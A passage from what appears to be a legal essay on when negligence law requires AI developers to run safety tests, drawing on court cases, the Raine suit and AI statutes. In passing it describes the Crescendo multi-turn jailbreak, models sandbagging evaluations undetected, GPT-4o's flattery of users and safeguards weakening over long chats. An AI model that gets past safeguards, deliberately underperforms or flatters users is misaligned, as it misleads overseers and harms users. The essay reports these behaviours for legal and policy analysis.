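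Once competitors run the test, the developer can hardly call it impractical. The expert then has to form an opinion on whether the developer had a duty to run it by the date of the injury, because a duty that arose only in December doesn't help someone whom the chatbot injured in June.

No single stage is enough to make a test mandatory. AI researchers publish thousands of papers a year, and a lab could not run every proposed test and still release models. A well-replicated test may cost more than the harm it would prevent. A cheap test may catch nothing, and a test may be popular because models pass it easily. The stages can also occur out of order, or one may be missing. In *The T.J. Hooper*, for example, the tug owner lost even though only one tug company supplied its boats with radios, because the radios were cheap and plainly useful.

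### X-rays and the fear of lawsuits

X-rays passed the early stages quickly. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery in the last days of 1895, and within weeks physicists in other countries had repeated it with equipment they already owned. In December 1896 a Denver judge, Owen LeFevre, admitted X-ray photographs as evidence in *Smith v. Grant*, a malpractice suit. James Smith had injured his leg falling from a ladder, and his surgeon had treated the injury as a bruise and recommended exercise. The photographs indicated a fracture.

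That didn't oblige surgeons to X-ray every suspected fracture. Exposures were long and could burn the patient, and a picture taken from the wrong angle could make a well-set bone look crooked. In 1900 a committee of the American Surgical Association concluded that the benefits did not yet justify using X-rays in every fracture case.

The historian Tal Golan describes how doctors and courts received X-rays in *The Emergence of the Silent Witness* (2004). Surgeons worried that a patient who could walk well would see an imperfect bone in an X-ray and sue. But surgeons could also use X-rays to defend their treatment, and they began taking them partly for protection in lawsuits. As more surgeons did so, those who had no X-ray became harder to defend.

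This history complicates the use of adoption as evidence. Wide use of a test is evidence of its value when firms adopt it because it works, but mostly reflects legal caution when they adopt it to have something to show a jury. X-rays spread for the second reason, which made little difference in the end because they turned out to be extremely useful. An AI test that spreads for the same reason may turn out to measure very little, and a developer would then look careless for skipping a test that wasn't worth paying for.

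### *Helling v. Carey*

The Washington Supreme Court went further in 1974, when it required a test that experts in ophthalmology said was unnecessary. Barbara Helling began seeing two ophthalmologists, Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin, in 1959. She returned repeatedly in the 1960s with eye trouble, which they attributed to her contact lenses. In October 1968 they measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision.

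Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent, without sending the question to a jury. It called the pressure test simple, inexpensive and harmless, and quoted Hand's opinion in *Hooper*. In a separate opinion, one justice would have preferred strict liability, because the doctors had done what their profession expected.

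Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that measured health professionals against the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in their profession. Many doctors assumed this restored custom as the standard. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the same court disagreed. It noted that the legislature had changed "practiced" in an earlier draft of the bill to "possessed". Doctors could possess the knowledge needed for a test and still fail, as a profession, to use it. Few courts in other states have followed *Helling*.

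The court's facts look weaker now than they did in 1974. A survey by the law professor Jerry Wiley suggested that many Washington ophthalmologists had already been testing younger patients, so the experts may have been wrong about the custom. The test was also less accurate than the court assumed. In the Baltimore Eye Survey, which James Tielsch and colleagues reported in 1991, only about 47% of people with glaucoma had eye pressure above the usual cutoff, as did about 8% of people without it.

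The people in that survey were 40 or older. If the same rates applied to younger patients, testing 25,000 of them would produce roughly 1,900 false alarms and have about an even chance of finding the one real case. The test cost very little, but the court left out the cost of examining the healthy people the test flagged. In 2022 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, still found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults without symptoms.

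Helling, though, kept coming back with eye trouble that treatment hadn't fixed. A court could have required doctors to test only patients like her, and that narrower duty would have held up much better against the later evidence. The same distinction could help with AI. It is much easier to argue that a developer must run a cheap test for a flaw its own users keep reporting than that it must look for every flaw anyone has described.

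### Untested updates

Some omitted tests are so basic that a plaintiff hardly needs to discuss research. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million.

CrowdStrike's own investigation found that a new component expected 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed this because they accepted any value in the last position. An automated checker then approved the update, and CrowdStrike released it broadly without first trying it on a small group of customers.

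Delta sued in Georgia that October. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of *Delta v. CrowdStrike* to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, which in Georgia means a failure to take even slight care. She pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on one computer. CrowdStrike blames much of the loss on Delta's slow recovery and says their contract limits what Delta can claim. Like the *Garcia* ruling, this decision resolved only a motion to dismiss, so it doesn't establish what CrowdStrike had to test.

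A crash like this is an easy case for the Hand formula because the test costs almost nothing, finds the error nearly every time, and rarely flags a working update. Few AI failures can be tested for so cheaply and reliably. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The update had done well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

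Researchers at Anthropic published tests for sycophancy, or flattery, in October 2023. OpenAI acknowledged that eighteen months later it was studying the problem but had no specific test for it among the checks it ran before an update. It promised to add one, and a developer that omitted such a test now would have a much weaker excuse.

### A breach that the plaintiff can't connect to the harm

When a test is unreliable, its sensitivity affects both breach and causation, but the law sets a different threshold for each. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model contains a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm. A test for the flaw costs $1 million and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Each alarm, true or false, costs $20 million to resolve, mostly because it delays the release.

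The expected harm is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. A test with sensitivity *s* prevents that fraction of it. Its cost has three parts: the test itself, the false alarms, and the work on real flaws. Under the Hand formula, omitting the test is negligent if

s × $10 million > $1 million + (98% × 10% × $20 million) + (s × 2% × $20 million)

The right-hand side is $2.96 million plus $0.4 million × s, so omitting the test is negligent once its sensitivity, s, exceeds 2.96 ÷ 9.6, or about 31%.

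If the developer skips the test and the flaw injures people, the injured people must prove that the test would probably have prevented their injuries. This requires the test to have a sensitivity above 50%, meaning that it detects the flaw in more than half of the cases where the flaw is present.

| Sensitivity | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Is skipping the test a breach? | Would the test probably have prevented the harm? |
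|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.0 million | $3.04 million | No | No |
| 40% | $4.0 million | $3.12 million | Yes | No |
| 60% | $6.0 million | $3.20 million | Yes | Yes |

Between about 31% and 50%, the developer has been careless, but the plaintiff can't prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Under the ordinary causation rule, the developer pays nothing, though some courts relax that rule in certain kinds of cases. A developer could foresee this and skip a test that was worth running.

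The example assumes that the flaw is certain to cause the full $500 million if nobody finds it, that the developer always fixes what the test finds, and that the fix works. It also assumes that the test's sensitivity is known, which is rarely true of AI evaluations. If a fix works only 80% of the time, the threshold for breach rises to about 39% and the threshold for causation to 62.5%, which widens the gap between them.

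False alarms have the opposite effect. If a test wrongly flags 30% of sound models, skipping it isn't a breach until its sensitivity reaches about 72%. At that false-alarm rate, any test good enough to be required is also good enough to prove causation. The gap between those two thresholds closes once the false-alarm rate passes about 19%. It is uncomfortable that the developer escapes the accusation of carelessness only because the test is worse.

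If the developer has kept the same version of the model, an expert can run the omitted test on it after the harm. This gives AI plaintiffs one advantage over Barbara Helling, whose eye pressure in 1965 could not be measured later. If the test finds the flaw in nine runs out of ten, its average sensitivity across other models hardly matters. The expert would have to use the test as it existed at the time, because a test designed after the complaint could be tailored to the flaw the complaint describes. The developer would also have to hand over the model or let the expert use it.

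### Is red-teaming already the standard of care?

Some scholars think red-teaming has already become a test that developers must run. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, call it "the industry standard of care" and argue that failing to do it rigorously would be strong evidence of breach. They propose that courts infer a developer's fault from how its system works, treating the system's safeguards as evidence of how careful the developer was and its recorded risk scores as evidence of what the developer could foresee.

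The claim about red-teaming is stronger than the sources cited for it, none of which is a court decision about what reasonable care requires. The sources are a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025; a voluntary risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and promises that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, which bound only those companies.

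Still, the labs' behavior supports Mukherjee and Chang better than the documents they cite do. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, lists red-teaming among the company's ordinary methods. Its main American competitors describe similar work. Many publications discuss red-teaming, free tools for it exist, and testers in different organizations regularly use it to find serious flaws. If a leading lab released a powerful chatbot without any red-teaming, an expert would have little trouble calling that unreasonable.

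Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will go further. In the cases they surveyed, failing to meet a standard was rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. They also think that AI standards have arrived unusually early, before the field has settled engineering practices. Engineers normally write standards after years of learning from accidents what goes wrong. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards mainly to support expert testimony and as evidence that a precaution was feasible. They acknowledge that their sample of reported cases is fairly small, but their prediction fits how courts have treated custom since *Hooper*.

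Red-teaming also varies widely in depth, as do the labs' tests for biological risk. Mukherjee and Chang themselves cite research which found that weaknesses persist in models even after extensive red-teaming. A company that does no red-teaming would breach a duty to red-team, but most lawsuits will be about whether a company tested for the right weaknesses.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* is about what a developer tested and for how long. Adam Raine, from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

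According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google launch, and that this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into seven days. Tech Policy Press reports the allegation that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that the earlier date "made proper safety testing impossible".

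Other plaintiffs make the same accusation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed employee: "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokesperson told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

If OpenAI did abandon its own testing plan, the plan would be useful evidence, because it would suggest that the company's experts thought the longer tests were worthwhile and affordable. The plan wouldn't settle the standard of care, because a company may plan more than the law requires, and courts don't want to punish companies for making ambitious plans.

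The plan also has to cover the kind of harm at issue in the lawsuit. The tests that OpenAI rushed through in a week, according to a 2024 Washington Post report, were a new set for catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons. More weeks of those tests might have revealed nothing about how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager. To prove causation, the Raines need to show that OpenAI would have used the time it cut to test conversations like their son's, or that a careful developer would have added such tests.

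Their lawyers' other argument meets this need better. In the *First Amended Complaint*, Edelson PC infers from OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5 that it had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. ChatGPT encourages long conversations, and according to the complaint, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April 2025. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows.

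The post is good evidence of what OpenAI knew in August 2025 but weaker evidence of what it knew in May 2024. Edelson PC alleges that the company either found the problem during the shortened tests or learned of it in the following months. In the first case, the claim is that OpenAI released a model it knew was flawed. In the second, the claim is mainly about what the company failed to do while it kept running the service.

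By May 2024, developers had notice that a chatbot's safeguards could weaken over a conversation, and they had an inexpensive way to test for this. In February 2023, Microsoft had limited conversations with its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to five turns, explaining that very long sessions could confuse it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers described Crescendo, an attack that gets around a model's safeguards by escalating gradually over several messages. Microsoft's free testing tool could already automate attacks of that kind. But nobody had yet published a well-validated test of how a chatbot treats a vulnerable person over weeks or months, and there is little sign that competitors were running one.

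OpenAI also did more red-teaming than the phrase "a single week" suggests. Its GPT-4o system card, published that August, describes more than 100 outside red-teamers working from early March to late June 2024, partly in multi-turn conversations. This helps OpenAI show that it made an effort to test the model. But it also means that OpenAI had people who could have tested long conversations about self-harm, and that some of the red-teaming continued for six weeks after the launch.

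OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, and accounts of its answer concentrate on causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts before he ever used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes a passage that lists misuse and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI had not responded to the claim that it rushed GPT-4o to market, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025).

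The 100 referrals could help either side. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it often worked. They also fit the pattern OpenAI described in its own post, where ChatGPT may give the right referral at first but an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The model would have scored high on a test that counted referrals, but it might not have scored high on one that examined what else it said in the same conversations.

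OpenAI would have a stronger state-of-the-art defense if the court asked what tests the industry ran in May 2024 than if it asked what tests were feasible then, because it was already possible to simulate a long conversation. OpenAI was still providing GPT-4o when Adam died, so the Raines can also ask what the company should have tested in the eleven months before his death.

No court has decided any of this. The Raine case is one of twelve that a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination also rely on a breach of a statute to prove negligence. This could let those plaintiffs avoid much of the argument about testing practice.

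By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift thinks the litigation could last for years. The latest reported step came in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

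The general duty to red-team is therefore close to established for a leading lab, but the duty to test long conversations about self-harm, which is the one that matters to the Raines, was still forming when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The Raines have good evidence of notice and feasibility by that date, but much less evidence that labs had adopted such a test or that its accuracy was known. If a leading lab released a model today without testing such conversations, an expert could fairly call the omission unreasonable, since OpenAI already simulates them.

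### Interpretability

Interpretability has not got nearly as far. Yao (2026) writes in *Acting with AI* that interpretability "cannot bear the evidentiary weight that tort adjudication demands". Yao would have courts rely on a step-by-step record of what the user and the system did to find where the system departed from what the user had authorized. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange meetings or a speaking slot at Davos, and it committed him to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. A court could use a log to find when that happened, without anyone examining the model's activations.

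But Yao objects to using interpretability after an injury, as proof of what a model "decided". A developer could also use it before release, as a precaution. It would then only need to find enough flaws to justify its cost, not explain the model's decision to a jury, just as a smoke alarm is worth installing even though it is poor evidence of what started a fire.

As a precaution, interpretability has clearly passed the first stage. Researchers have published extensively on it, and every leading lab knows about it. Tools are also available. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open models, in 2024, and Anthropic released software for tracing a model's internal computations in May 2025. These tools require access to a model's weights, which a developer has for its own models. Skilled people are scarcer than software, and interpreting the results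 still makes a thorough audit expensive.

The main weakness of interpretability audits is replication. Most successes involve flaws that researchers planted, and some methods became less accurate on larger models. Without a known sensitivity and false-alarm rate, nobody can do the calculation above for these audits, so an expert who called omitting one unreasonable would be offering little more than a personal opinion. Adoption is also partial. Anthropic and OpenAI both take readings from inside their models, but for different purposes, and there is no agreed result that should stop a release.

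A court should therefore not hold a developer negligent today merely because it didn't search its model's internals for unknown flaws. The answer could differ for a narrow probe for one known danger. In January 2026 Google DeepMind researchers reported that their work had informed probes that detect misuse in versions of Gemini available to users, and Anthropic described a similar use of internal activations to block dangerous requests. These probes run on live conversations and need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations they read. Developers can also measure the probes' accuracy on many examples.

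If other labs confirm those results and adopt the probes, omitting one could become hard to justify within a few years, well before a full interpretability audit becomes a duty. A developer that has already built a probe faces more legal risk. If the probe gives a reliable warning and the developer releases the model without investigating, a plaintiff can claim that it ignored a known warning, which negligence law has long covered. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that every careful developer would have built a probe.

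## How far have legislatures and regulators set the standard?

A legislature could end much of the argument about testing by naming the tests developers must run. Federal rules do this for car crash safety, but no American legislature has done it for AI. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a testing plan and follow it. The European Union requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and a code of practice supplies the detail. NIST, the federal standards agency, offers voluntary guidance. A lawyer in an injury case can use any of these texts, but some will carry much more weight than others.

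### How a written rule enters an injury case

A written rule has the most force when it triggers negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety statute is itself a breach of the standard of care. The jury then doesn't have to decide whether the person who broke it was careless. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit and killed a man driving a buggy after dark without lights, and his widow sued the driver. New York's highest court held that an unexcused failure to carry the lights required by statute was negligence in itself, and that jurors could not treat it as a minor lapse. This hurt the widow's case because her husband was responsible for the lights.

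The statute must aim to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Courts also excuse some violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the court did not hold it against two pedestrians that they had walked on the wrong side of a highway, because traffic was much heavier on the lawful side. In California, a violation creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

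The violation must also be related to the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that a chiropractor without a medical license had injured her. The court held that the missing license didn't show that he had treated her carelessly. Hurwitz and Lu suggest that an AI company could be in a similar position if it ignored the EU's preferred standards but followed comparable ones from elsewhere.

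A rule that can't support negligence per se may still be evidence. A plaintiff can use it to show that a precaution was well known and practical, and a defendant can point out that it complied with the rule. But compliance with a statute is normally a minimum, so a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. Compliance is a defense in itself only under a safe harbor, which protects a defendant from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Hurwitz and Lu think many AI companies want standards partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and warn that statutes rarely give that protection unless the legislature specifically grants it.

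Suppose a statute required every chatbot that answers medical questions to pass a test in which the user mentions a drug at least thirty messages before asking for advice. If the developer in the warfarin case had skipped that test, the injured man could prove breach just by showing that it had done so. He would still have to show that the test would probably have prevented his injury.

For most injuries, today's AI rules can only be evidence of the standard of care and do not set it. The AI laws that mention testing mostly concern catastrophes, and they usually require a developer to describe its tests rather than run a particular one. Courts apply negligence per se more readily to a statute that demands a specific act, such as turning on headlights, than to one that leaves the method open.

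### SB 1047

California came close to imposing a broader testing duty in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that were very expensive to train. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

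According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill defined "covered guidance" to include NIST guidance and industry best practices, among them the testing procedures of developers of comparable models. One lab's new test could therefore have become part of the guidance for its competitors.

The final version of SB 1047 was looser. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that amendments replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", the ordinary language of negligence. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a new board would have issued guidance on preventing risks. Developers would have had to consider that guidance, along with industry best practices and NIST's advice, but would not have had to follow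 it.

The bill also listed factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the rigor of the developer's evaluations and how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers. These factors were to be "relevant but not conclusive", which is close to what Hand said about custom in *The T.J. Hooper*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and not on how people would use them.

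### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose work led to a lighter bill, SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). One version would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety plans. An earlier analysis by the same committee explains that the delay was meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted version does not require these audits.

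SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main testing duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments and "industry-consensus best practices". With each new model, the developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

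New York arrived at almost the same text by a different route. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the original RAISE Act would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law, and Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

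The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of the testing clauses in California's SB 53 word for word. But it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" a subject, while SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. This gives New York's attorney general a slightly better argument against a vague framework.

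| | SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the tests concern | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or similar | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Testing duty | Assess the model before release, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a framework, follow it, and summarize the results | Same as SB 53, but describe the framework "in detail" |
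| Link to outside standards | Consider industry best practices and NIST guidance | Describe the approach to national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Describe in detail how the developer handles the same standards and practices |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | Describe any use of outside assessors | Same as SB 53 |
| Who can seek penalties for failing to follow the framework | Attorney general | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

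Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines what counts as an industry-consensus best practice. The legislatures have left that to the people who design evaluations and the labs that adopt them. If researchers develop a better way to detect sandbagging and the leading labs agree to use it, every large developer will have to explain how it deals with the new method, even if the law doesn't change. But a developer can meet this requirement by explaining why it doesn't use the method.

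A promise in the framework is much more binding. Suppose a lab promises two weeks of outside red-teaming for biological risks before each major release, gives the testers three days, and someone then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills sixty people. The attorney general could seek a penalty, and the families could argue that the lab broke a statute meant to prevent this kind of disaster. That is the best case for negligence per se that either law offers. The families would still need to show that the full two weeks of testing would probably have prevented the deaths.

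The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general. This argument is stronger in New York, where the act expressly creates no private right of action. But negligence suits predate both laws, which provide that their duties add to those under other law and don't limit existing remedies. Even if a judge rejected negligence per se, the families could therefore sue for ordinary negligence in either state and use the broken promise as evidence.

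A lab can reduce this risk by promising less. This is a serious weakness because published frameworks already score badly for detail, and developers now have a legal reason to keep them vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that SB 53 is hard to update. A state agency must review the law's definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes. The group wants federal agencies to set minimum safety measures based on the best industry practices and enforce them.

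Neither law would help the man in the warfarin case much, because both address catastrophic harm and his was a single stomach bleed. He could cite both legislatures' finding that the major developers have established published frameworks "as an industry best practice". That helps prove a custom of publishing frameworks, but it doesn't show that any developer tests for drug interactions.

### Article 55 and the European code

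The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must evaluate their models using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

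Article 55 does not specify which protocols to use. Providers can show that they comply by relying on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Official European standards will eventually give providers more certainty. Hurwitz and Lu point to Article 40, under which a provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Signing the code, by its own terms, is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

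The code's safety chapter distinguishes best practice from the state of the art. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A lab that matched every competitor could therefore still fall short of the state of the art, though it would have a good argument that it had complied with California's clause about industry-consensus best practices.

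The code requires signatories to use evaluation methods that suit the model and the risk. Its examples include:

- sets of questions and answers, benchmarks and practical tasks
- red-teaming and other adversarial tests
- studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous
- simulations
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it

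Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code also requires evaluations to be valid both within the test and beyond it, and others should be able to reproduce them. Testers must try to draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deceives them, for example by sandbagging. Signatories generally also need qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

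These requirements closely match the main weaknesses of current evaluations, but researchers can't yet meet some of them reliably. In AISI's auditing game, testers couldn't tell sandbagging models, which underperform on purpose, from ordinary ones. A provider can use the best available method and document its limits, but it can't promise to catch every sandbagging model. If "state of the art" means the best method that exists, that provider complies, even though its results may still be inaccurate.

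OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its other means of complying are adequate.

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but those with models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

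None of that money goes to an injured person. The new Product Liability Directive helps victims when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent their kind of harm. But a developer would argue that Article 55 was written to prevent large-scale dangers, not a mistake about ibuprofen. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to link a breach of AI rules to an injury, but it dropped the plan in 2025.

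### What NIST recommends

American law has no equivalent of the European code. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and very general. It advises organizations to test their systems before release and regularly afterward, document their methods, and involve people who didn't build the system. An expert witness could cite it against a developer that did none of this, but it wouldn't help a jury choose between a ten-message test and a forty-message one.

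Newer guidance is more specific. In January 2026 NIST published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, prepared by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It explains how to decide what to measure, choose a suitable benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results. The draft is limited to tests that a program can run and score, so it leaves out much of red-teaming and any trial with human volunteers.

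A NIST report on statistics, published the following month, addresses a mistake the developer in the warfarin case might make. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions the benchmark represents. The developer may know precisely that its model answered 97% of a fixed set correctly but be much less certain how well it will answer the next thousand questions from the public.

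In court, this guidance will mostly support or undermine expert testimony. A plaintiff's expert could say that the developer ignored well-known advice about uncertainty, and the developer's expert could say that the test followed NIST's recommendations.

The federal government could give CAISI a larger role. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would establish the center in law under a director who oversees evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Days before the draft was released, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A developer that declined a free government review might have trouble justifying that decision to a jury.

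### Bills that would change who has to prove what

Some proposals would change liability itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model state bill from July 2026, would settle the argument in *Garcia* by defining a frontier model as a product. It would attribute harmful outputs to the model, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

The model bill tells courts to consider whether testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigor and independence. It lists capability evaluations, red-teaming by people with enough time and access, tests in any high-risk field where people will foreseeably use the model, and new tests after a major change. The man in the warfarin case could rely on almost all of these provisions, because medicine is a foreseeable high-risk use and the developer tested that use only with isolated questions.

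The bill treats the state of the art as relevant but not as a complete defense. A developer that met it could still lose if its model fell short of the practices the bill lists. Complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat liability either, although the drafters put that rule in a paragraph about indemnity contracts. Developers would have to keep test results for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing results would have hurt the developer's case. Missing records would therefore be a greater legal risk than poor testing. A jury would still decide what counts as "reasonable", so developers could not learn from these provisions how much testing is enough.

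Rhode Island's S0358, which was in a state Senate committee in June 2025, would make a developer's testing almost irrelevant to liability. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that when an AI system injured someone who wasn't using it, the developer would be liable if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or acted intentionally. The developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care. If a claim depended on a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had it unless the developer proved otherwise.

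Under S0358, a cyclist hit by an AI-controlled delivery robot would need to show that a person who steered the robot that way would have been careless, but would not need an expert on simulation tests. The rule would not help the man with the sore knee, because he was using the chatbot himself.

A proposed U.S. Senate bill would cover more people. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, which would cover financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that a safer one existed. That would remove an important defense for a developer whose model has a known flaw that nobody can fix.

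Other bills would protect developers from liability. California's SB 813 proposed protecting those that comply with standards from approved third parties. A 2025 Senate bill, the RISE Act, would give developers immunity from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The bill requires disclosure but no minimum score, so a developer could qualify by accurately reporting a bad result. This approach relies on professionals to read the disclosures and know how to act on them.

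### Anthropic's draft and the dispute over evaluators

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a lab and its most advanced models. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

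The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators.

For the standard of care, Hashim's more important criticism is that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Hashim prefers a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set requirements for evaluators, though he thinks Anthropic's draft is better on company security and the risks of automated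 AI research.

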